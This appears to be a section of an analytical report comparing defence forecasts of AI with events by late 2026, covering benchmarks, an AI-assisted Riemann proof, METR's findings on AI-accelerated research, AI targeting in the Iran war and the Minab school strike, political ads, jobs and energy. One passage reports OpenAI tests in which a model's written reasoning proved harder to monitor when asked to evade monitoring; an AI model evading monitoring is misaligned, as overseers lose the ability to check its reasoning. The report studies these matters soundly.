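Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this research for Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past exercises, including those of Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti.

His first complaint is that long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A machine that beats people at chess might count, or one that does well on IQ tests and can do nothing else. Researchers can drop such statements or interpret them, and either choice affects the score. Kott and Perconti dropped items like "growing role of information", and also whole publications that had few technical details. This didn't necessarily raise the score, since almost any assessor would have marked that item as true. But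 the 76 per cent applies only to the clearest statements in the clearest publications, and many sentences in a report like *Global Trends 2040* are much less clear.

Hindsight affects how assessors interpret old forecasts. An assessor reading an old sentence about automatic targeting already knows which systems exist and can easily decide that the forecaster meant one of them. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their assessors had to guess what forecasters meant and may have guessed differently.

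Applying a scoring rule mechanically can be just as bad. In footnotes to the essay, Open Philanthropy gives examples from the BryceTech study it paid for. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985, but BryceTech marked it as a miss by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Other forecasts predicted no event that could be dated, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, yet BryceTech gave many of them a timing error of zero.

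Muehlhauser's objection about baselines is harder to answer. A score of 76 per cent is impressive only if an informed person making little effort would have scored much less. A poll of educated people at the time, or a simple extension of existing trends, could have tested this, but the studies had neither. BryceTech found that every method did better than random guesses about dates, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing.

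This objection applies especially to the military study, because nearly all of its 81 statements are predictions that something will exist. Only a handful, all from O'Hanlon, are predictions that something will not happen. Someone who said yes to every idea in the defence magazines of 1995 might have scored about as well as the experts. A small study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti cite had a better design. In 1981 its researchers described 18 developments and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions, or 72 per cent, were right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in 20, so the result is weak evidence of skill.

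The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts on politics and economics more rigorously. Every question had a fixed set of answers, and the forecasters gave probabilities, so he could compare their forecasts with chance. Experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. Non-experts did slightly better than experts on the longer forecasts. These forecasts were short-range and not about technology, but technology studies would also need fixed answers and probabilities to tell whether forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy.

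Kott and Perconti had anticipated part of the criticism. They pooled several forecasters so that one unusually accurate forecaster could not inflate the result, and they scored readiness instead of impact because assessors can judge it more objectively. They agree that the failure to count missed technologies is a profound limitation, and that missing a technology can be as serious as wrongly predicting one. This limitation matters a great deal for AI, because most of these scoring rules would not penalize RAND's list of applications for 2020 or the National Intelligence Council's 2008 list of disruptive technologies for omitting it.

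Two months after Muehlhauser's essay, Kott argued that forecasting will never be exact but can reduce the number of failed weapon programmes if armed forces do it continuously and learn from their mistakes. Muehlhauser responded to the poor evidence in a similar way, saying that Open Philanthropy would keep making forecasts with probabilities and check them as they came due. The two disagree more about how good the old forecasts were than about what to do next. A LessWrong reader who replied to *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objected to the question itself, because some things are easy to predict decades ahead and others are impossible. The difference in accuracy between forecasts about computers and forecasts about guns supports this objection.

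Better records alone would not fix forecasters' incentives. Muehlhauser notes that many long-range exercises seem to have had no concrete plan to check the results, which would have left their forecasters with little to lose by being wrong. The Army scientists whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they learned little about their own fields from a study like STAR 21, but it helped them justify their plans and budgets to the Army's leaders. A forecast can be useful for this purpose without being accurate, and a promising date will usually be more useful than a distant one.

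### What the scores imply for AI dates

NATO's horizon dates and Japan's Delphi medians both come from experts, and in these studies experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Planners therefore have more reason to believe that AI will become important to armed forces than that a particular kind of AI will mature in 2030 or 2035. To improve the dates, assessors could start from a measured trend, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI systems or in the length of the tasks those systems can complete, and ask experts where the trend might break.

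Reding and Eaton's horizon of 2030 for advanced algorithms was a ten-year forecast, so under the 30 per cent rule it would count as correct if the actual date fell between 2027 and 2033. Fewer than two in five of the forecasts that Fye and colleagues checked over that time span fell within the margin. NATO's later band of "2035 or later" can't be scored this way because it is open-ended.

AI is an information technology, the category in which forecasts have been most accurate, but that record comes mainly from communications, sensors and ordinary computing. There is less evidence on forecasts about AI itself, and it is less favorable. STAR 21 was roughly right that neural networks and military robots would arrive, though it expected the networks a few years too early, and it was largely wrong about what the robots would be used for. If that pattern holds, a ministry that prepares only for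 the uses of AI listed in an assessment is likely to spend part of its money on the wrong ones. It would do better to keep some of the budget uncommitted until the uses become clear.

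## AI capability forecasts compared with what had happened by late 2026

By December 2026, only a few of the dates the assessments had forecast for AI had passed. But results from 2025 and 2026 show which forecasts AI had already surpassed and which still had time to come true.

In the table, "early" means a technology arrived before the expected date, and "not yet due" means the forecast can still turn out right or wrong. A technology meets NATO's horizon date only when it has been proven in real missions, so strong commercial models don't show whether NATO's forecasts were right. Text in quotation marks is quoted word for word.

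| Source and year | Statement | Expected date | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | "truly intelligent robots are unlikely to emerge by 2025" | After 2025 | Robots remained specialised | Right |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Unmanned systems "with a much greater level of autonomy" in use | 2025 | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities | On time |
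| US Army, 2016 | Software agents work in customer service and teaching | 2045 | Language models do both | Early |
| O'Hanlon, 2018 | High odds of major breakthroughs in AI and big data | 2020-2040 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | On time |
| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | AI research shows early signs of "reaching a plateau" | 2020 | Progress continued, then sped up | Wrong |
| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | "vulnerability seeking agents" for cyber operations, part of applied AI | 2030 | A commercial model finds and exploits unknown flaws | Early as a capability, not yet due as a military system |
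| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | Advanced algorithms fully mature | 2030 | Deep learning is in wide use, brain-like chips are not | Not yet due |
| Reding and Eaton, 2020 | AGI "unlikely" within 20 years | After 2040 | AI is very strong at some mental work and uneven at the rest | Not yet due |
| ODNI, 2021 | AI "will benefit almost every aspect of life" | 2040 | Some benefit in many fields | Too vague |
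| Reding and colleagues, 2023 | Next AI winter "in 5-10 years" | 2025-2030 or 2028-2033 | No fall in progress | Not yet due |
| Reding and colleagues, 2023 | Advanced AI fully mature | 2035 or later | Commercial models have much of the ability described | Not yet due |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | AI that codes or develops itself is "not an implausible development" | "longer term" | AI speeds up AI research, under human direction | Early, in part |

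None of the verdicts is "late", partly because of the date of the check. A technology that a forecaster in 2020 expected in 2040 can arrive early by 2026, but it cannot be late until 2040 has passed. A check in 2026 will therefore find more forecasts that put AI too late than too soon, even if both mistakes were equally common.

The dates set in the two 2008 forecasts have passed, and both forecasts were right. The OECD's researchers rated the best AI systems of late 2024 well below human level at handling objects, so a "truly intelligent" robot was still some way off. The forecast of greater autonomy is loose, and driverless taxis easily meet it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities by 2025. The cars drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped, and remote staff help them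 when they get stuck.

The table omits some statements because a verdict on them would mean very little. The UK Ministry of Defence's statement about language barriers in 2055 was already true when it was published, and nobody can say whether Japan's emotion-reading "artificial intelligence chip" has arrived.

### The plateau of 2020 and the record in mathematics

Reding and Eaton did not explain how they would measure the plateau they saw in March 2020, and it is hard to think of a measure that would show one. OpenAI published GPT-3 that May. By late 2024 the standard mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the leading models, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write a harder test, FrontierMath.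 At first the leading models solved less than 2 per cent of it.

In July 2025 Epoch AI added an even harder level, Tier 4, to the FrontierMath benchmark. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. Each spent several weeks on research in their own field and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best model scored about 5 per cent at launch, though *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports 6.3 per cent.

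GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, or 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before.

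Part of the rise comes from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If no model could have scored on those 19, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 per cent on the old version equals about 60 per cent of the other 31. The rise from there to 97.6 per cent is still large, but smaller than the rise in the published scores.

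Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems that were private in the old version, so it could have trained its models on them. The results don't suggest that it did, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and only 25 per cent of the others.

Models can also answer test questions correctly by taking shortcuts. At launch, the few correct Tier 4 answers relied partly on true assumptions that the models had not justified. According to QbitAI, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

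The clearest evidence against a plateau is a mathematical proof rather than a test result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs.

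People still played an important part in the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A quarter of the AI experts surveyed in 2025 put the chance that AI would solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040 at 30 per cent. In September 2026, little more than a year after the survey, OpenAI released a solution to one of the other problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

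### How far AI is from AGI

Reding and Eaton judged that AGI was unlikely before 2040, which is still 14 years away. They define AGI as "human-level generalised intelligent behaviour", which requires more than excellent mathematics, and AI's results have been uneven even in mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he thought both important and difficult. Each of the five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000 for all the attempts.

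The test is harder than ordinary research in one way, because the model has to write its proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing the code. The low score is still a useful correction to the headlines, because AI companies choose which successes to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations are no substitute for a systematic study.

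Generality is closer to what Reding and Eaton meant by AGI, and ARC-AGI-3 tests a part of it by putting a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person who took the test on 96 per cent of the levels.

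The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in use, since people learning a game also remember their earlier thinking, but the lower one is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. Neither shows that Astra can do most human work. On AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, it scored 41.4 per cent. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the results leave open whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work.

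The forecast can therefore only fairly be rated "not yet due". Even if a company builds AGI in 2030, that alone won't prove Reding and Eaton wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen and 20 per cent may have been a sensible estimate in 2020. It was also close to what AI researchers thought at the time. A forecaster who gave the same estimate in late 2026 would need to explain why the results of the previous two years had not raised it.

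### Two readings of "2035 or later"

The date that Reding and colleagues gave for advanced AI looks very different depending on what the respondents were dating.

If the forecast refers to a military system at TRL 9, its date is at least nine years away. An armed force would have to test and approve such a system and prove it in operations, and none of Astra's scores is evidence that anyone has done so. The forecast could still turn out too cautious. If an armed force proves the technology in 2030, the forecast date will have been at least five years too late.

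If Reding and colleagues meant the science, they were probably already wrong. The "third wave" of AI combines learning with reasoning and can explain itself. ARC Prize found that Astra built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, writing the rules of the game as logical statements. That is close to the mixture of learning and reasoning that Reding and colleagues hoped for, and Astra was on sale less than four years after their survey closed.

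Explanation remains a weakness of AI systems, so the caution about it in NATO's survey was justified. In tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because Astra has more control over what it writes and solves problems in fewer written steps. A more capable model will not necessarily give commanders a more reliable explanation of why it recommends an attack.

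### AI research and the missing winter

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, is the best evidence on progress inside a leading company. It suggests that AI was not entering a winter.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewing about 15 employees and studying staffing, computing power, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models. Growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at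 about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

The figure of two is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, which suggests that part of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to do best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

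Even the low end of the range means faster progress, though, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A winter could still begin before 2033, for example if a serious fault were suddenly discovered or if investors lost patience while the technology was still improving. But the mechanism that Reding and colleagues described, in which the faults of existing methods lead to disappointment, has not stopped progress so far.

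The UK Ministry of Defence had placed AI that codes or develops itself in the "longer term", but a substantial part of this was real within about two years. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. People still choose the goals and run the company, so AI does not yet develop itself in the full sense.

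In 2023 Reding and colleagues at NATO listed "using AI to bootstrap the development of AI" among the ways AI would be disruptive over the next 20 years. They gave it half a line in a list about computing, between new algorithms and data analysis tools, with no separate date or rating. It deserved far more space, because if AI does speed up its own development, every other date in their table should be earlier.

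Respondents to Japan's 2024 survey made a similar mistake when they rated AI that forms and tests hypotheses as less important than AI that eliminates medical errors. METR's findings suggest that AI is already helping with research, at least into AI itself.

### Conjecture cards that now describe real events

Reding and Eaton's AI chapter ends with nine conjecture cards for discussion. Reding and colleagues kept all nine almost word for word in 2023 and added three. Several of the conjectures have nearly come true, but scoring them as forecasts would be unfair because they have no dates and nobody at NATO claimed they would happen.

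| Card | First published | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates or detects fake media | 2020 | Creating convincing fakes is easy, detecting them is not reliable |
| AI advises commanders in real time with "human-like reasoning" | 2020 | NATO bought Palantir's Maven system in 2025 to support its headquarters, but officers decide |
| Soldiers' equipment translates languages, body language and emotions | 2020 | Translation works well, the reading of emotions is doubtful |
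| AI systems "are co-authors and may hold patents" | 2023 | Claude helped find a major proof, but American and British courts do not accept an AI as an inventor |
| General AI surpasses humanity | 2023 | Has not happened |

The cards often described what AI would be like better than the tables did. A reader of the card on co-authorship would have been less surprised by the Riemann proof than a reader who saw only "TRL 3-4, 2035 or later". But a deck that covers a dozen imagined uses will usually contain some good guesses, and because this one gave no dates or probabilities, a planner could not have used it to decide which uses to prepare for.

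### Direction, speed and form

The assessments were mostly right about the direction of change. Nearly all of them expected AI to become more capable and more important, apart from the lists from 2006 and 2008 that left it out. Reding and Eaton warned of a plateau and doubted AGI, but in the next paragraph they predicted that AI would "augment science and increase the rate of innovation". Their forecast was broadly right about the longer term, although they were wrong about a plateau in the near future.

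Forecasts of how fast AI would advance have a more mixed record. In work done on a computer, such as mathematics, programming and finding security flaws, AI has advanced faster than the assessments of 2020 to 2024 suggested. For robots and other machines in the physical world, the cautious forecasts have been more accurate.

Defence assessors were not alone in underestimating AI. Epoch AI's page of sample problems once warned that AI might not solve some of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems for decades, but models had solved all of them within 14 months, according to QbitAI. In 2024, the leading mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems in the original FrontierMath might hold out for several years. It is unreasonable to blame a NATO office for misjudging the pace of progress over 20 years when the people who write the tests were so wrong about the next two.

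Even some very bold forecasts have proved roughly accurate. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judges from METR's result that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme. He considers simple extrapolation only one possibility, because the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

The assessments were least accurate about how AI would progress. NATO's experts expected AI to advance by needing less data, imitating biology more closely and adding explicit reasoning to statistical learning. In 2020 Reding and Eaton hoped for algorithms that needed fewer labelled examples and could cope with new situations. Language models partly fulfilled that hope, since they learn from ordinary, unlabelled text. But they used far more text and computing power than earlier systems, and in 2023 Reding and colleagues still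 described a "reduced need for data" as a driver of progress.

The 2023 appendix on AI does not discuss large language models as a technology in their own right. GPT-3 had been public for almost three years, so this omission is harder to excuse than the one in 2020. The appendix does include "chat-bot" among its keywords and mentions systems that can hold "human-like" conversations. It also lists transformers, the networks behind language models, as a kind of recurrent network, although their main innovation was to do without recurrence.

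The omission matters because a general-purpose model changes how a forecaster should date applications. Reding and colleagues listed 15 promising applications of AI, from cybersecurity to scientific discovery, as if each were a separate line of work. OpenAI tested one model on many of the same kinds of task:

| Kind of work | Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | ExploitBench | 100% |
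| Research mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Scientific work | Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 63.4% |
| Business tasks | AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The scores show that a company can change the state of many fields in one day by releasing a single model. Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench and 22.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at medicine.

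Giving each application a separate date hides their dependence on the same technology. A ministry that expects AI to be useful for logistics in 2028, for intelligence reports in 2031 and for cyber defence in 2034 might plan to hire and train people for each in turn. If all three depend on the same kind of model, they could become technically possible in the same year, and the ministry would have to test three systems at once with staff for one. O'Hanlon had made a related mistake with drones by rating technologies separately. The separate applications turned out to share a single technology, language models, and none of the assessments published before ChatGPT gave a date for it.

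## Expected effects and adoption compared with the evidence from use

The assessments contain more forecasts about what AI will do to armed forces, politics and work than about when it will mature. These effects depend on how people use AI, so the benchmark scores and proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about them. By late 2026, more direct evidence had come from a war, an American election campaign, call centres and electricity grids. Most of it covers only two or three years, which is long enough to show which effects have begun but not how large they will be in 2040.

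### Decision speed and the war on Iran

The main military benefit NATO expects from AI is a "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation and act on it sooner and better than an opponent. Reding and Eaton expected AI to provide it by turning large amounts of sensor data into information a commander can use. Military planners describe decision-making as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. AI can shorten the first two steps by picking out what matters in images and messages, and the third by proposing courses of action. If one side completes the loop in an hour and the other needs six, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

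The United States used AI in this way on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's model Claude provided additional reasoning within the system. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

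Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI let work that used to take hours or days be done in seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said threat intelligence now reached a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That is at least 400 times faster, easily enough for a "revolutionary" rating on NATO's impact scale. However, these are not independent measurements, because they come from people responsible for using the systems, and a serving Air Force officer wrote the article that collects them.

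The speed did not bring a quick end to the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

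Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help. If earlier air campaigns also failed without AI, the outcome in Iran is poor evidence that AI made things worse. Cooper, by contrast, says the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Those objectives are narrower than ending the war on American terms, so a commander can meet them without giving the president a victory.

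Reding and Eaton warned that more data and better algorithms would not necessarily produce better decisions. They also quoted the historian Williamson Murray's view that how armed forces fit a technology into their concept of fighting matters more than how sophisticated it is. But NATO's impact ratings do not reflect either warning, so a system can earn the top rating for its speed alone, even if it does not help to win a war.

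### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike by late November. Much of the public account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation.

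American databases listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017 new walls and entrances seem to have separated the school from the base next door, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated record went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

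AI's share of the blame for the Minab strike is in dispute. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven too much. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

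All three could be right. The software may have worked as designed and a person may have approved the target, but the approval was worth little if that person assumed the software had already checked the record. Old data can also cause such a disaster without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the American government blamed outdated databases.

AI probably reduced the chance that somebody would catch the mistake. It cut work on the target list from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk by about 90 per cent, with the one at Central Command going from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

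If checking the records for one target took an hour, checking a thousand would take 1,000 hours, or just over eight days for ten people working 12-hour shifts. Software that compiles the target list in minutes saves none of this time unless it also checks the records. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and the feature has reportedly caught some anomalies.

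NATO's assessors had foreseen the general problem. Reding and colleagues warned in 2023 that some people would trust AI too much, and the NATO Science & Technology Organization explained in 2025 that allied forces keep humans "in the loop" because AI is imperfect. The Minab strike shows a weakness in that safeguard, because a human can prevent a mistake only with enough time and information to question the AI's output.

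### Public trust and political advertising

The NATO Science & Technology Organization expects AI to damage trust in governments, institutions and science by making false material cheaper, more convincing and faster to spread. It also expects disinformation to increase distrust and polarisation, which in turn makes people readier to believe and share it. Some obvious remedies can backfire. The organisation cites research in which warning labels made readers distrust accurate information, and other studies in which people who searched online to check a false story became more likely to believe it.

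Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to one count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, but the multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000.

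Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, which is about as deceptive as hiring an actor. But one video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue, which is close to what NATO feared.

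NATO was therefore right that AI-made political content would spread quickly. The spending figures do not show whether voters believed the advertisements or trusted institutions less after seeing them. Trust in the American government had also been low for decades before AI could generate video. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare people who saw such material with similar people who did not.

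The midterm advertisements also came from a different source than NATO's main example, automatically generated posts about the alliance on Russian-language social media. Domestic groups paid for the advertisements. Foreign campaigns may also have been active, but a count of advertising spending would miss most of them because they can post for free under false names.

The NATO Science & Technology Organization was wrong when it wrote in 2025 that no methods existed to measure how AI chat functions persuade people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had already measured this. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model, which argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model argued for the truth in that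 experiment, but a propagandist could presumably use the same ability to spread falsehoods.

### Jobs and output

The US Army's analysts warned in 2016 that automation could displace hundreds of millions of workers. NATO Allied Command Transformation was more cautious, expecting unemployment in particular sectors and a need to retrain workers. The NATO Science & Technology Organization added that automation would probably displace many low-skilled workers, raise demand for highly skilled ones and concentrate markets in fewer companies.

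Call centres are a good place to look for these effects, because language models can do much of their work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

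The fall is less than 2 per cent a year, and it is not universal. The Philippine industry association says its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies may be moving work there from richer countries even as they automate some of it. AI may not be the only cause of the global decline, since the timing alone cannot separate its effect from that of a weak economy or a change in how customers shop.

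In an earlier study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. If every call centre made the same gain and customers had no more problems than before, the industry would need 13 per cent fewer agents (1 − 1/1.15). The actual fall in the number of agents is less than half of that. Many companies may not have adopted such tools yet, or cheaper support may have led customers to ask for more of it.

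The assistant helped the least experienced agents most and the best agents little. This partly conflicts with NATO's expectation that AI will favour the highly skilled, at least among people who keep their jobs. The result would matter less to novices if their employer replaced the whole team with a chatbot.

Claims about the wider economy have weaker support. The NATO Science & Technology Organization states that AI "is already having a profound effect" on productivity in many industries. One of the two sources it cites is a March 2024 Goldman Sachs article about signs that AI would eventually have such an effect. PwC's figure of $15.7 trillion for 2030 will be hard to check even then, because nobody can observe what the economy would have produced without AI.

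Users can also misjudge whether AI makes them more productive. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust claims based only on what users report.

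### Electricity and materials

The NATO Science & Technology Organization warned in 2025 that future AI and quantum computing would need an "enormous amount of energy", which it did not quantify, and scarce elements such as gallium and germanium. It expected climate change to make both the energy and the elements harder to supply, and expected anyone who could develop the technologies more cheaply to have an advantage. Reding and Eaton's 2020 summary of the obstacles to AI covered unreliable systems, law and trust, but not electricity.

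Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that their use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, or roughly 390 terawatt-hours.

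Use would therefore grow by about 16 per cent a year. Data centres would still take only around 3 per cent of the world's electricity, so "enormous" is an exaggeration globally but accurate locally. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and not all of them will go ahead.

The agency also identified somewhat different bottlenecks from those in NATO's assessment. Slow grid connections are holding back growth, as are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers join chips together and connect them to other parts. A ministry that stockpiled gallium in response to NATO's warning could still wait years for a transformer. The general warning was sound, and it concerns one of the few effects in the 2025 edition that readers can already compare with measurements.

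### AI in combination with other technologies

Reding and Eaton expected AI to speed up science by finding overlooked results in existing research, identifying promising areas and improving researchers' tools. By late 2026, AI had sped up work most in mathematics and AI research, where computers can quickly check much of the work. Progress in biology is slower because somebody still has to test each design. Even so, the NATO Science & Technology Organization reported in 2025 that combined use of AI and synthetic biology had increased significantly within a year, in areas such as protein design and drug delivery.

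These are examples of convergence, the mechanism behind most of the large effects in the assessments. Reding and Eaton use the term for combining technologies in a new way to create a disruptive effect. They thought six combinations would strongly influence future military capabilities.

| Combination | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Data, AI and autonomy | Cheap, widely spread sensors and unmanned systems that give a decision advantage |
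| Data, AI and biotechnology | New drugs, genetic modifications and living sensors |
| Data, AI and materials | Materials with unique physical properties |
| Data and quantum technology | Better sensors, secure communications and computing, in 15 to 20 years |
| Space and quantum technology | A new class of sensors on satellites |
| Space, hypersonics and materials | Cheaper and more reliable craft for extreme conditions |

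In the first combination, sensors collect data, AI interprets it and suggests an action, an unmanned vehicle carries out the action, and the vehicle's sensors collect new data on the result. Each part is of limited use alone. A thousand cheap sensors produce more images than people can study, and AI without sensors has nothing current to interpret. But errors also pass from one step to the next. In Minab, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, an old database entry became a recommended target because later steps treated it as reliable.

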